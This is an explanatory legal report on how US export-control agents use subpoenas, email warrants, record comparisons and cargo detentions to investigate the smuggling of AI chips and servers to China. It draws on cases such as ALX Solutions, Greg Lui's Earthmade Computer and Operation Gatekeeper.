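The U.S. Code lets BIS subpoena testimony or "books, records, and other writings" without going through a judge or prosecutor. BIS can demand documents that Part 762 exempts from its recordkeeping rules, such as a sales summary, if the company has them. It can also subpoena people who never exported anything, such as an American landlord who rented a warehouse to the suspect.

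A company has to hand over its own copies of emails with a customer, but agents need a warrant, not just a subpoena, to search the customer's own email account.

If the recipient of a subpoena refuses to comply, BIS has to ask a federal district court to enforce it. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts generally enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific and the documents are relevant. A reluctant company can still delay the handover for weeks or months by making BIS go to court.

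ECRA's confidentiality rule restricts what the government may release, but it does not stop a supplier from warning its customer about a records request. For bank records, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 normally requires an agency that subpoenas an individual's records to send that person a copy of the subpoena and allow ten days to object, or fourteen if the copy is sent by post. A judge can allow the agency to delay this notice. The act protects individuals and very small partnerships but not corporations, so BIS can subpoena a shell company's account records without notifying its owner.

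Some cooperative companies prefer a subpoena to an informal request because they can tell an angry customer that they had no choice. BIS's lawyers can also use the subpoenaed documents in a civil penalty case.

### Grand jury subpoenas

A federal grand jury is a panel of citizens who decide whether to indict. Prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name without needing a judge's approval or probable cause. These subpoenas bind people and companies anywhere in the United States. A recipient can ask a judge to cancel one as unreasonable or oppressive, but judges seldom do. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a judge can cancel a subpoena for irrelevance only if there is no reasonable possibility that the documents will help the inquiry. A witness who refuses to comply without good cause can spend up to 18 months in jail for contempt.

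Grand jury secrecy binds the jurors, the prosecutors and the agents who assist them, but not the witness, so a server maker can generally tell its customer about a subpoena. Anyone who does so to help destroy evidence risks an obstruction charge. A bank employee, by contrast, commits a crime simply by telling the customer if the inquiry concerns money laundering or certain other financial crimes. Export violations are not among those crimes, but a judge can order a bank to stay silent in other cases too.

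A grand jury subpoena is often the best way to trace a suspect's money without alerting the suspect. Its main drawback is that BIS's lawyers usually cannot use grand jury material in a civil penalty case without a court order. If agents think a case may end in a civil penalty, they have good reason to collect the basic documents themselves before prosecutors take over.

### What each set of records can prove

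The chip or server maker has the order, the buyer's certifications and usually the serial numbers. An end-user certificate proves what the buyer told the seller and who signed it, but not where the goods went. In the Georgia case, English allegedly signed one for the second Thai company too, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two US citizens charged*. If other evidence shows that a certificate is false, the certificate becomes evidence of deceit.

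Serial numbers can link a server found in Shenzhen to a particular sale. They are weaker evidence that a server is still at its declared site, because people can move the labels. In the Supermicro case, workers allegedly used hair dryers to move serial number labels from real servers to dummies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

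A request for repairs or technical support may reveal where a server is really running. But Nvidia said diverted products would get "no service, support or updates", according to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. Buyers of smuggled servers therefore have little reason to contact Nvidia. A large installation with no support requests is slightly suspicious, but the operator might have its own engineers.

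A distributor's records connect the maker's sale to the next buyer. They show who negotiated the price, who collected the goods and whether the distributor had any other customers for them.

Freight forwarders receive the shipper's instructions and issue waybills, transport documents that describe the cargo and name its sender and recipient. The airline's own waybill may list only the forwarders at each end, so agents also want the forwarder's waybill. A separate Census Bureau rule, *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every party to an export, including the airline or shipping line, to keep its shipping documents for five years.

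Some of these records contain little information. In the Texas investigation, a logistics company's representative told agents that orders typically gave only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, according to Fox. The company could still help establish the route. Shipping records showed that GPUs due for collection from a supplier on 14 March 2025 reached the logistics company's New York warehouse the next day. The representative said that a logistics company in China had asked for them to be sent there.

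Bank records show who paid, when and how much, but rarely what the money bought, so agents have to match the amounts and dates to invoices. Fox did this for a Houston company that bought at least $60 million worth of GPUs. The company received at least $1.5 million directly from the Hong Kong logistics company that he alleged was the real customer for some of the GPUs, and more through front companies.

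The government's export filings are the easiest records to get, and agents can search them without alerting anyone. They list the exporter, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the value and the classification. But the exporter or its forwarder supplies this information, so if a smuggler declares GPUs as "adapters", the government's database will list them as adapters.

### The ALX Solutions case

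ALX Solutions was a small company in El Monte, California. According to the BBC, court documents listed three known employees: Chuan Geng, who handled the finances; Shiwei Yang, the secretary; and an unnamed chief executive. The owners formed the company 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it later exported, according to Morrison Foerster.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged Geng and Yang with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. The criminal complaint relied on several sets of records that were inconsistent with one another.

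Freifeld reported for Reuters that ALX bought more than 200 H100 chips from Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024 and declared that the end users were in Singapore and Japan. Those 200 chips would have cost less than $5 million at the average price Hsu agreed with Lenovo in the Texas case, about $23,000 per GPU. If the total was really tens of millions, ALX must have made other purchases that Supermicro's records alone could not account for. Prosecutors also accuse the pair of exporting GeForce RTX 4090 graphics cards.

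The export records covered a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. ALX had told Supermicro that some of the end users were in Japan, which is not among these destinations. ALX had also listed the forwarders as the "ultimate consignees", or final recipients, Morrison Foerster wrote, although forwarders ship goods for others and have little use for H100s themselves. ALX allegedly classified the chips as EAR99, the catch-all category for goods that no specific control covers, and failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

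The clearest mismatch was in the payments. The companies that supposedly received the goods never paid ALX for them. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation. For example, a Chinese parent company might pay for servers at its Singapore subsidiary. But the November 2023 rule on customers with Chinese parents would have covered that sale too. Geng and Yang had no licence, and ALX probably needed one if the Chinese company was the real customer in January 2024, even if the chips never left Singapore.

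The records did not show what the two defendants knew, but their phones allegedly contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. Investigators seized both phones and searched the ALX office shortly before the Justice Department announced the charges on 5 August.

The ALX case has probably produced at least one conviction. In January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). In June, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The place, nationality and value all fit the ALX case, so the defendant was probably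 Geng or Yang. Because this is not certain, the claims about both remain allegations.

### Comparing the quantities

Agents can also compare the number of servers listed in different records. The figures below are invented and cover four buyers that each claim to run American-made servers at a data centre in Malaysia.

| Invented buyer | Maker's records of servers sold | Servers declared for export | Servers found at the site | What the figures suggest |
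|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | The papers are consistent with the site |
| B | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 servers may still be in the US, or may have left under a false description |
| C | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 servers left the US and are in transit, in storage, at another site or in another country |
| D | 60 | 100 | 100 | The buyer got 40 servers from someone other than the maker |

For Buyer B, agents would ask the US forwarder to identify who collected the missing 40 servers. They would also check whether the maker had shipped any directly from a factory abroad, since those would not appear in US export filings. For Buyer C, they would want the instructions to the Malaysian forwarder and any contract for a second data centre. The missing 70 justify a serious inquiry, but they don't prove that anything went to China. Buyer D may have done nothing wrong, but the maker's records are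 incomplete.

Even Buyer A's perfect match depends on a reliable inspection, because someone could have put dummy servers in the racks. Agents also have to use the same unit in every column. For example, one company might list Hsu's order from Lenovo in baseboards, which each carried eight GPUs, while another might list it in GPUs.

### When the records mislead

Documents that agree with one another may all come from the same person. If a smuggler writes the purchase order, signs the end-user certificate and gives the forwarder its instructions, the export filing will match those documents. In the case of Janford Realtor, a Florida company that prosecutors describe as a front, the defendants allegedly created fake contracts with end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Agents therefore need at least one record from someone outside the scheme, such as a bank or a foreign customs service.

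Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in California, was arrested on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China with "false paperwork and shipments through third countries", according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The charges are unproven. One purchase order covered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Both documents were consistent with a lawful sale, but an alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 servers had gone to China.

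The payment test that worked against ALX would have been weaker in Earthmade's case. Two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024, so the money came from a country on the declared route. An agent might still have asked why shipping companies were paying for the servers, since customers normally pay such companies to carry goods.

A chip maker's records may also end well before the chips reach their final buyer. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors, which sell to others. According to Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Nvidia says it tracks all GPU transactions, including resales of older models. That claim is hard to reconcile with the number of alleged smuggling schemes that bought genuine chips, although Nvidia may know more about resales than outsiders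 do.

BIS is leading an investigation of Apex Logistics, a Singapore freight forwarder, over shipments of Supermicro servers that may have reached China. Business Standard's *US probes Singapore-based Apex Logistics over alleged Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Apex works for the customers that buy servers and has no direct business relationship with Supermicro. Supermicro's files may therefore not show the route. US officials suspect that the servers went from Taiwan to the United States, then to another Asian country and then to Hong Kong, and that drivers took them from there into mainland China, according to The Business Times' *Singapore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling*. Apex says it is cooperating, and the reports of the investigation mention no charges against it.

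The documents for the last part of a chip shipment's journey are usually abroad. BIS can demand them under Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations, but a US court has little power to enforce that demand against a Malaysian trucking firm with no American business. Prosecutors can ask the other government for help, but this is often slow and depends on that government's willingness. Records in China are harder to get because a 2018 law forbids companies there to give evidence to foreign criminal investigators without official approval.

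Banks are easier to reach, because many foreign banks need access to the US financial system. In *In re Sealed Case* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in a North Korea sanctions inquiry.

Foreign authorities may also bring their own cases. Singapore prosecutors have charged two men from Aperia Cloud Services, a local technology company, with defrauding Dell and Supermicro by falsely promising that servers would stay with the authorised end users, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Singapore police can get records in Singapore that BIS cannot compel, but Singapore decides what to share with the United States.

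Even companies that cooperate can take a long time to produce records, because they may have to search several offices' files, translate messages and have lawyers review everything. The Apex inquiry began before President Biden left office in January 2025 and was still open in late August 2026. It concerns shipments from 2024, so a substantial part of the five-year time limit has already passed.

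Any of these requests can also alert the suspect. A salesperson may warn a good customer, or a forwarder may ask the customer why an agent wants last year's waybills. The suspect can then delete messages, move servers or, as the Texas network allegedly did, prepare a false explanation. Agents can reduce this risk by starting with export filings and bank records and leaving any company that may be loyal to the suspect until last.

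## Search warrants for email accounts

Business records show what a seller declared and who paid. In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted wilfully, and invoices rarely show that. But the people in a smuggling scheme have to tell one another, often in writing, where the servers are really going so that someone can arrange the last leg of the trip to China.

A server maker can hand over the emails it exchanged with a suspect, but not those the suspect sent to a partner in Hong Kong, which are usually stored by a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Except in emergencies and a few other cases, federal law bars the provider from giving them to the government voluntarily, so agents need a warrant.

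### What each legal tool can obtain

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how the government gets information from companies that carry or store messages. Its main provision for investigators is section 2703, titled *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* in the U.S. Code. Investigators must meet a higher legal standard to get more revealing information. For message contents, the table gives the rule that courts and prosecutors now follow, which is stricter than the text of the statute.

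| Tool | Who approves it | What investigators must show | What the email provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | No one outside the agency | Nothing | Keep a copy of what it holds for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked again |
| Subpoena | BIS or a prosecutor | Relevance to the inquiry | Disclose the customer's name, address, login times, network addresses, length of service and means of payment |
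| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Also disclose other records about the account, such as the addresses it exchanged mail with |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Also disclose the messages and attachments themselves |

If agents suspect that a Malaysian buyer is a front, a subpoena might show that someone in Shenzhen logs in to the buyer's account, and a court order might show that the account sends daily emails to a logistics company in Hong Kong. Neither would reveal the contents of the messages, but together they could help agents establish probable cause for a warrant. *A Poor Craftsman Blames His Tools* (Carlson, 2026) notes that by 2008 every federal court to consider the question had found that the Fourth Amendment does not protect subscriber details.

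BIS cannot use a court order or a warrant in a purely civil inquiry, because the order requires an ongoing criminal investigation and the warrant requires evidence of a crime. Its lawyers have to get the emails from the company or the account holder instead.

A preservation request is the fastest of these tools. An agent can ask the provider to copy an account the same day a tip arrives, before a supplier warns the customer, and then spend the next few months building the case for a warrant. The provider keeps its copy even if the suspect later deletes messages.

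### Why agents need a warrant for the messages

Under the text of section 2703, the government needs a warrant only for emails that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, it can use a subpoena or a court order if it notifies the customer, and it can delay that notice. The text would therefore allow an agent in 2026 to subpoena most of the emails relevant to a 2024 sale.

The Sixth Circuit rejected that approach in *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Steven Warshak's company sold a supposed male enhancement pill and enrolled customers in repeat deliveries without their consent. In October 2004, investigators asked his email provider, NuVox, to preserve his future messages. They obtained about 27,000 emails without a warrant, using a subpoena in January 2005 and a court order in May. Warshak learned of this only in May 2006.

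The court compared email with letters and telephone calls. Police cannot open a sealed letter at the post office without a warrant, even though postal workers could open it themselves. The judges held that people have the same reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a commercial provider, so the government needs a warrant based on probable cause. They also held that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to obtain these emails without such a warrant.

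Prosecutors could still use Warshak's emails because the agents had relied in good faith on a statute that no court had struck down. The Sixth Circuit warned that officers could not make the same argument after its decision.

*Warshak* binds only federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and Carlson notes that another appeals court called it "closer to a lonely outlier than to a representation of consensus" in 2018. Investigators face less uncertainty than that description suggests, because the Justice Department adopted a policy of seeking warrants for the contents of emails in criminal cases nationwide, and the large providers insist on them. An OEE agent in California or Georgia would gain little by trying a subpoena.

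### Secrecy orders and data held abroad

The government does not have to tell customers that it has obtained a warrant for their email. The provider can normally tell them, so prosecutors often ask the judge for a secrecy order under section 2705. The judge must find reason to believe that telling the customer would lead to a serious harm, such as flight, destruction of evidence or intimidation of witnesses. Prosecutors in chip cases often have a plausible argument for secrecy, because a suspect with partners in Hong Kong may be able to leave the country and have colleagues delete their copies of the messages.

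Under section 2713 of the Stored Communications Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce any data in its possession, custody or control, even if the data are on a server in Ireland or Singapore. A US warrant can therefore reach the Gmail account of a Malaysian trader who has never visited the United States. Congress added the section in 2018 to settle whether warrants covered data stored abroad. A federal appeals court had agreed with Microsoft in 2016 that they did not, and the government had taken the question to the Supreme Court.

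The provider can object within 14 days if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. The first such agreements were with the United Kingdom and Australia, neither of which is a usual transit country for smuggled chips.

### Whether OEE agents can apply

ECRA lets BIS "execute warrants", but only officers in categories approved by the Attorney General may ask a judge for one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization Of Federal Law Enforcement Officers* includes in those categories anyone whom a federal statute authorises to execute search warrants, and it lists the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) by name. OEE agents can therefore apply for warrants without going through the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations.

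Under the same regulation, BIS agents may seek a warrant without the agreement of the local US attorney's office only in a "very rare and emergent case". In practice, a prosecutor usually edits the agent's affidavit, decides which accounts to pursue and submits the application. A prosecutor who thinks the case is too weak or too small can therefore usually block the application.

Investigators can apply to a judge in the district investigating the crime, even if the provider is elsewhere. For example, a magistrate judge in Atlanta can order Google in California to produce an account. This appears to conflict with Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which generally limits magistrate judges to property within their district. Carlson reports that every federal appeals court to rule on the conflict has held that the Stored Communications Act prevails. She still wants the rule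 amended, in case a court decides that the Supreme Court's recent privacy decisions require a different result.

### From affidavit to evidence

The agent first writes an affidavit, a sworn statement that names the suspected crimes, such as conspiracy to violate ECRA or smuggling, and sets out the evidence for them. The affidavit must also connect the email account to the crime, because good evidence that a man smuggled servers does not justify reading every account he owns. If he sent the purchase order from one address and used another only for his children's school, the affidavit would support a warrant for only the first.

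The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to be searched and the things to be seized. For email, prosecutors usually do this in two attachments. The first identifies the account, and the second lists what the provider must disclose and, more narrowly, what agents may seize from it. In a chip case, the list of what agents may seize might cover messages about buying, shipping or paying for Nvidia GPUs, the identity of the end users, export licences, and who controlled the account, all within stated dates.

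A magistrate judge reads the warrant application without hearing from the suspect or the provider. Under Rule 41, the judge can question the agent under oath and must issue the warrant if there is probable cause. The agent has up to 14 days to serve it. No officer has to be present while the provider gathers the data, so agents typically submit the warrant electronically and wait for the provider to make the data available for download.

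The provider normally copies everything in the categories and dates listed, and agents, rather than the provider's staff, then select the messages that concern GPUs. Dennis's *Regulating Search Warrant Execution Procedure for Stored Electronic Communications* attributes this two-step process to the large volume of stored data. The 14-day limit applies only to the first step. Rule 41 sets no deadline for the agents' review, which can take months when the messages are in several languages and the writers use nicknames for products and buyers.

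Some of the emails may contain confidential legal advice, especially in export cases, because companies often ask lawyers whether a product needs a licence. Prosecutors commonly assign a separate filter team to find these privileged emails and keep them from the investigators. Defence lawyers object that the team still works for the government. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, approved a procedure that let the people claiming privilege review the documents first. This works after an open search of an office but is less practical while an email warrant remains secret. A client who uses a lawyer's advice to commit or hide a crime loses the privilege for those communications.

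### Probable cause in the Georgia case

The Georgia case, in which prosecutors accuse Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng of trying to send servers to China through Thailand, can illustrate what a search warrant application needs. The Department of Justice attributes the private messages it quotes only to "the investigation". The application described below, for the men's email accounts in the spring of 2024, is hypothetical.

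The anonymous email that BIS received early that year would be a poor basis for a warrant on its own. The agent could not tell the judge who sent it, how that person knew about the deal or whether the attached screenshots were genuine. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), in which police received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs. The Court said that the letter alone could not have justified a search. But detectives had watched the couple travel much as the letter's writer had predicted, and the Court found that the letter and these observations together were enough.

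The server maker's records could also support a warrant application in the Georgia case. The agent could cite English's certification that the servers were not going to China, his request to add Zheng to the compliance thread, the chip maker's failed check on the Thai buyer, and the second order in April for a different Thai company.

None of these facts proves a crime. A Thai buyer might use a middleman in Hong Kong, and a failed check might mean only that nobody answered the telephone. The second order is the most suspicious, because an honest distributor whose customer had just failed a compliance review would not usually return within weeks with another unknown Thai company seeking hundreds of the same scarce chips. Together with the tip, these facts were probably enough to show a fair probability that English's emails contained evidence of a crime. The seller's thread would also show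 which addresses the men used for the deal, linking those accounts to the suspected offence.

The case for searching Kelly's account would have been weaker. Apart from whatever the screenshots showed, his main connection to the sale was that English wanted him on the thread. The case grew stronger in February 2026, when officers found the "GPU Partnership" chat on his phone. An agent applying after that could quote his message about having customers in a country where such sales were banned. The chat would also help the agent choose a start date for the search, since the alleged planning went back to May 2023, five months before the order.

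An honest affidavit would include the facts that helped the suspects, such as that exports of these servers to a genuine Thai customer were lawful without a licence at the time. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant who shows that an agent lied in an affidavit, or recklessly disregarded the truth, can have the evidence excluded if the remaining facts would not have justified the warrant. Most appeals courts apply the same test to facts that an agent leaves out.

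### Overbroad warrants and long silences

An email account can hold ten or more years of medical, family and financial correspondence. Critics object that the government gets all of it to find a few dozen relevant messages. In 2014 John Facciola, a magistrate judge in Washington, twice refused to issue a warrant for an Apple email account for this reason. He wrote that prosecutors were abusing the two-step process, because Apple would have to disclose a large amount of mail for which they had not shown probable cause. He had suggested that Apple could do the search instead.

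The chief judge of the same court overruled him that August, reasoning that Apple's employees did not know the investigation and could miss an important message written in vague terms, and that agents who trained them would have to reveal the details of the case. The argument is persuasive in a chip case, because an employee searching for "H100" would not find an email that called the goods "adapters".

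Courts have been more sympathetic to complaints that a warrant has no time limit. In *United States v. Blake* (2017), the Eleventh Circuit criticised warrants for nearly all the data in a suspect's Facebook account, when investigators could have requested only data from the period of the alleged conspiracy. The court accepted a warrant for the same suspect's email because that warrant covered only certain categories of messages, but found its lack of a time limit "somewhat troubling". In *United States v. McCall* (2023), the same court said that a time limit will usually be the best way to narrow a warrant for a cloud account.

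The defendants lost both cases because the police had relied on the warrants in good faith, which is the usual outcome. A judge may agree that a warrant was too broad and still let the jury see the emails, so agents have only a modest incentive to request narrower warrants. The best chance to narrow a search comes when the magistrate judge first reads the application, but nobody argues for the account holder at that stage.

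An export conspiracy can justify a warrant with a fairly long date range, since the planning, order, shipment and cover story may span two years, but it seldom justifies searching the whole account. If the first known contact between two suspects was in May 2023, an agent should have to explain to the judge why emails from 2018 would help.

Another complaint is that agents can use a preservation request to have an account copied without any evidence and then never seek a warrant. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the *Warshak* judges cited, has argued that this copying is a seizure and should require a good reason. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), reasoning that the provider's copy did not interfere with the customer's use of the account.

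Secrecy orders have drawn the most resistance from providers. Microsoft sued the government in 2016, after courts issued it nearly 2,600 such orders in 18 months, about two-thirds with no end date. The company dropped the suit the next year, when the Justice Department told prosecutors to seek orders lasting no more than a year in most cases. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that barred Twitter for 180 days from telling Donald Trump about a warrant for his account. The judges found that the order would satisfy even the strictest free speech test because it was temporary and protected a continuing investigation.

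An order with an end date is a reasonable compromise in a smuggling investigation, where one warning could reach conspirators in several countries. But prosecutors can ask to renew it, and an account holder they never charge may not find out about the search for years, or at all.

### The Greg Lui case

A federal grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Greg Lui on 29 September 2026. Lui owns Earthmade Computer, the California company that allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. He faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls (maximum sentence 20 years), smuggling (10 years) and conspiring to launder money (20 years). The charges have not been proven. OEE, the FBI and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates crimes affecting the US military, worked on the case.

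Emails are central to the government's account, which Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026) reproduced from the official announcement. In January 2024, Lui allegedly emailed a conspirator that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted to buy 70 servers with restricted GPUs. He attached an export compliance form indicating that the company knew US law restricted the servers' sale, transshipment and export.

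Later that month, Lui sent a US manufacturer a purchase order for 27 of the servers at about $7,614,000, or $282,000 each. English's purchase order in the Georgia case listed a similar price of $266,330 per server. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer. In *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, Kovar (2026) found that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and one Dell model.

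The servers allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur, and then in March 2024 the co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that a buyer in China had received them.

#### What the emails could prove

The compliance form is good evidence that Lui knew about the restrictions, so he can't easily plead ignorance of the law. It is weaker evidence that he knew where the servers were going, because careful exporters also collect such forms, and a signed promise to obey US law might have reassured him. Prosecutors can answer that a transshipment company, which moves other people's goods, had no obvious use for 70 AI servers of its own.

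The March email does give the true destination, but someone other than Lui wrote it about two months after the order, and it does not show what Lui knew when the servers left Los Angeles. His lawyers may also try to keep it from the jury. Under the federal rules of evidence, prosecutors can generally use one conspirator's statement as proof against another only if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to advance it. Telling a government official where the goods had gone may not have advanced the conspiracy, unless the writer was trying to satisfy an official inquiry so that the business could continue. The announcement does not explain why the official received the email.

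Both emails concern a small part of the alleged scheme, since the 27 servers account for about 2.5 percent of the $300 million. To prove the rest, prosecutors will need more messages, a cooperating witness, or payment and shipping records that follow the same pattern. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the March email, as prosecutors describe it, mentions only a buyer based in China.

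#### How investigators got the emails

The indictment cites bank records and emails, according to the Los Angeles Times, but neither the newspaper nor the official announcement explains how investigators obtained them. Investigators could have used a warrant to search Lui's account. The conspirator who received the January email could also have handed it over, or agents could have found it on a seized computer. The manufacturer would have the purchase order in its files, and investigators could have subpoenaed it. The March email went to someone in the Malaysian government, which could have passed it to US authorities.

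Prosecutors do not have to disclose such details in an indictment. Courts usually keep the application for an email warrant sealed during the investigation, in a separate file from the later criminal case. The defence normally receives the warrant and affidavit after charges are filed. If Lui's lawyers ask the judge to exclude the emails, their motion should show which accounts agents searched, for what dates and on what evidence.

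#### Lui's plea and bail

Lui pleaded not guilty on 5 October, according to *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Prosecutors wanted him held because of the size of the case and his ties to Hong Kong, but the judge released him on bail of about $1.5 million, secured by his three properties. He may not leave the country or open new bank accounts, and he needs permission for transfers above $10,000.

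His lawyer argued that Lui would not flee because he had known since 2025 that investigators were looking at an associate in New York and that he would be drawn in himself. The lawyer said the associate's case involved $2.5 billion, the sum prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, although the newspaper did not name the associate. The argument helped Lui get bail, but it also means that he had at least nine months when he could have deleted messages. Nobody has accused him of doing so. A preservation request sent before he learned of the inquiry would have protected the messages in any account that investigators already knew about.

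### What email warrants miss

Section 2713 helps only with providers that a US court can compel. A buyer in Shenzhen may use QQ Mail or 163.com, whose owners, Tencent and NetEase, keep the accounts in China. Investigators can ask Beijing for legal assistance, but it has little reason to help enforce controls aimed at China. If the buyer writes from QQ Mail to a distributor's Gmail account, investigators may still get Google's copy, but messages between two people using Chinese providers remain out of reach.

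Encrypted messages pose a different problem because the provider cannot read them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can give investigators only some information about a user's account and contacts. To read the messages, agents need one of the phones used in the conversation or a backup stored without strong encryption. Investigators found some of the best evidence in the chip cases on Kelly's phone and, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025), on the phones of the two ALX Solutions defendants. Prosecutors in Operation Gatekeeper also rely on group chats. As smugglers move their frank conversations to encrypted apps, an email warrant may yield mostly purchase orders and false certificates.

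A provider can produce only the emails it still has. Warshak's email program downloaded his messages to his own computer, and NuVox generally deleted its copies afterward. NuVox still had the 27,000 emails only because investigators had told it to copy his future mail. Justice Department guidance advises against using preservation requests this way, and the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the practice was legal. An agent who follows the guidance can save only the messages that exist on the day of the request. To get later messages, the agent needs a further request and warrant, or a wiretap order.

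Agents also have to know that an account exists. A careful smuggler might use a company address with suppliers and a private one with the real buyer. Provider records sometimes connect the two, for example when both accounts have the same recovery phone number or are used from the same IP address. Agents then need separate evidence of probable cause for each new account. If the only trace of a partner is a WeChat nickname in someone else's chat, agents may have no email address to put in a warrant.

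## Inspecting goods: warehouse visits, detentions and checks abroad

A smuggler can describe goods as "adapters" in every email, invoice and export filing, and agents cannot prove the description false until someone opens the box. Agents also inspect goods that are about to leave the country, because a US court can do little about a server once it reaches Hong Kong.

Both reasons applied in the Texas case. On 10 May 2025, a representative of the logistics company told agents that 14 pallets were in its New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. The delivery orders did not describe the contents. Agents had no time to wait for subpoenaed records, because two "engineers" were due to inspect the goods on 12 May and the company would then truck the pallets to a shipping firm in New York.

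### Detention and seizure

Agents can detain goods temporarily while they find out whether the export is lawful. BIS's regulations (15 CFR 758.7) allow this whenever officers consider it necessary to make sure a shipment complies with the rules. The officers do not need probable cause, and the goods still belong to their owner. BIS may later release the goods, or the government may seize them.

Under a 1917 law (22 U.S.C. 401), authorised officers can seize goods if they have probable cause to believe that someone is exporting them illegally or intends to. The government can then start forfeiture proceedings to take permanent ownership. These cases generally follow customs rules, so once the government has shown probable cause, the burden of proof shifts to whoever claims the goods.

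Neither ECRA nor the regulation specifies how long a detention may last, but the Constitution sets a loose limit. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), a case about cash seized by customs officers, the Supreme Court accepted an 18-month delay before the government filed for forfeiture. It told judges to weigh the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner had asked for the property back, and whether the delay had harmed the owner's case.

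An owner who wants detained chips back has to come forward and explain the sale, usually with invoices and proof of payment. An honest exporter can do that in a few days, but a smuggler has to abandon the chips or make up a story, which may be better evidence of intent than the chips themselves.

Agents can open outgoing cargo at a port or airport without a warrant under the border search exception. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, applied this exception to luggage leaving the country in *United States v. Ezeiruaku* (1991). The exception is harder to justify at an ordinary warehouse, so agents there would normally want a warrant or the consent of someone who controls the building.

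### Operation Gatekeeper

Two BIS agents described the Texas investigation, which the government calls Operation Gatekeeper, in sworn affidavits. Fox wrote one to support a complaint against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. Christopher O'Neill, an agent in the bureau's New York office, wrote the other in December 2025 to support a complaint against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology business in Brooklyn. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty, and the agents' accounts of their conduct are allegations.

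#### The Atlanta detention

Alan Hsu, the Texas businessman, got his first order of GPUs from Lenovo out of the country without much trouble. In October 2024 he bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million and told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States. A courier flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong, according to The Wire China.

BIS agents stopped the next shipment, the 32 baseboards, in Atlanta in February 2025. According to CyberScoop, its shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods. The detention kept the boards in the United States but alerted Hsu, who switched to a network of warehouses around New York. His next consignment reached one of them on 15 March, eight weeks before agents learned of the pallets in New Jersey.

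#### The New Jersey warehouse

On 12 May an undercover agent spent about an hour in the New Jersey warehouse and talked in Mandarin with one of the engineers. The engineer said that he and his colleague had to cover all the original Nvidia labels for "export purposes". When the agent asked what the export problem was, the engineer said they should not discuss it. The agent watched them stick on labels with the brand name "SANDKYAN", which agents could not trace to any real company.

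Neither affidavit gives the legal basis for the visit. The logistics company leased the building and its representative was already helping the agents, so the company probably consented. If it did, the agent could report whatever the engineers did in front of him.

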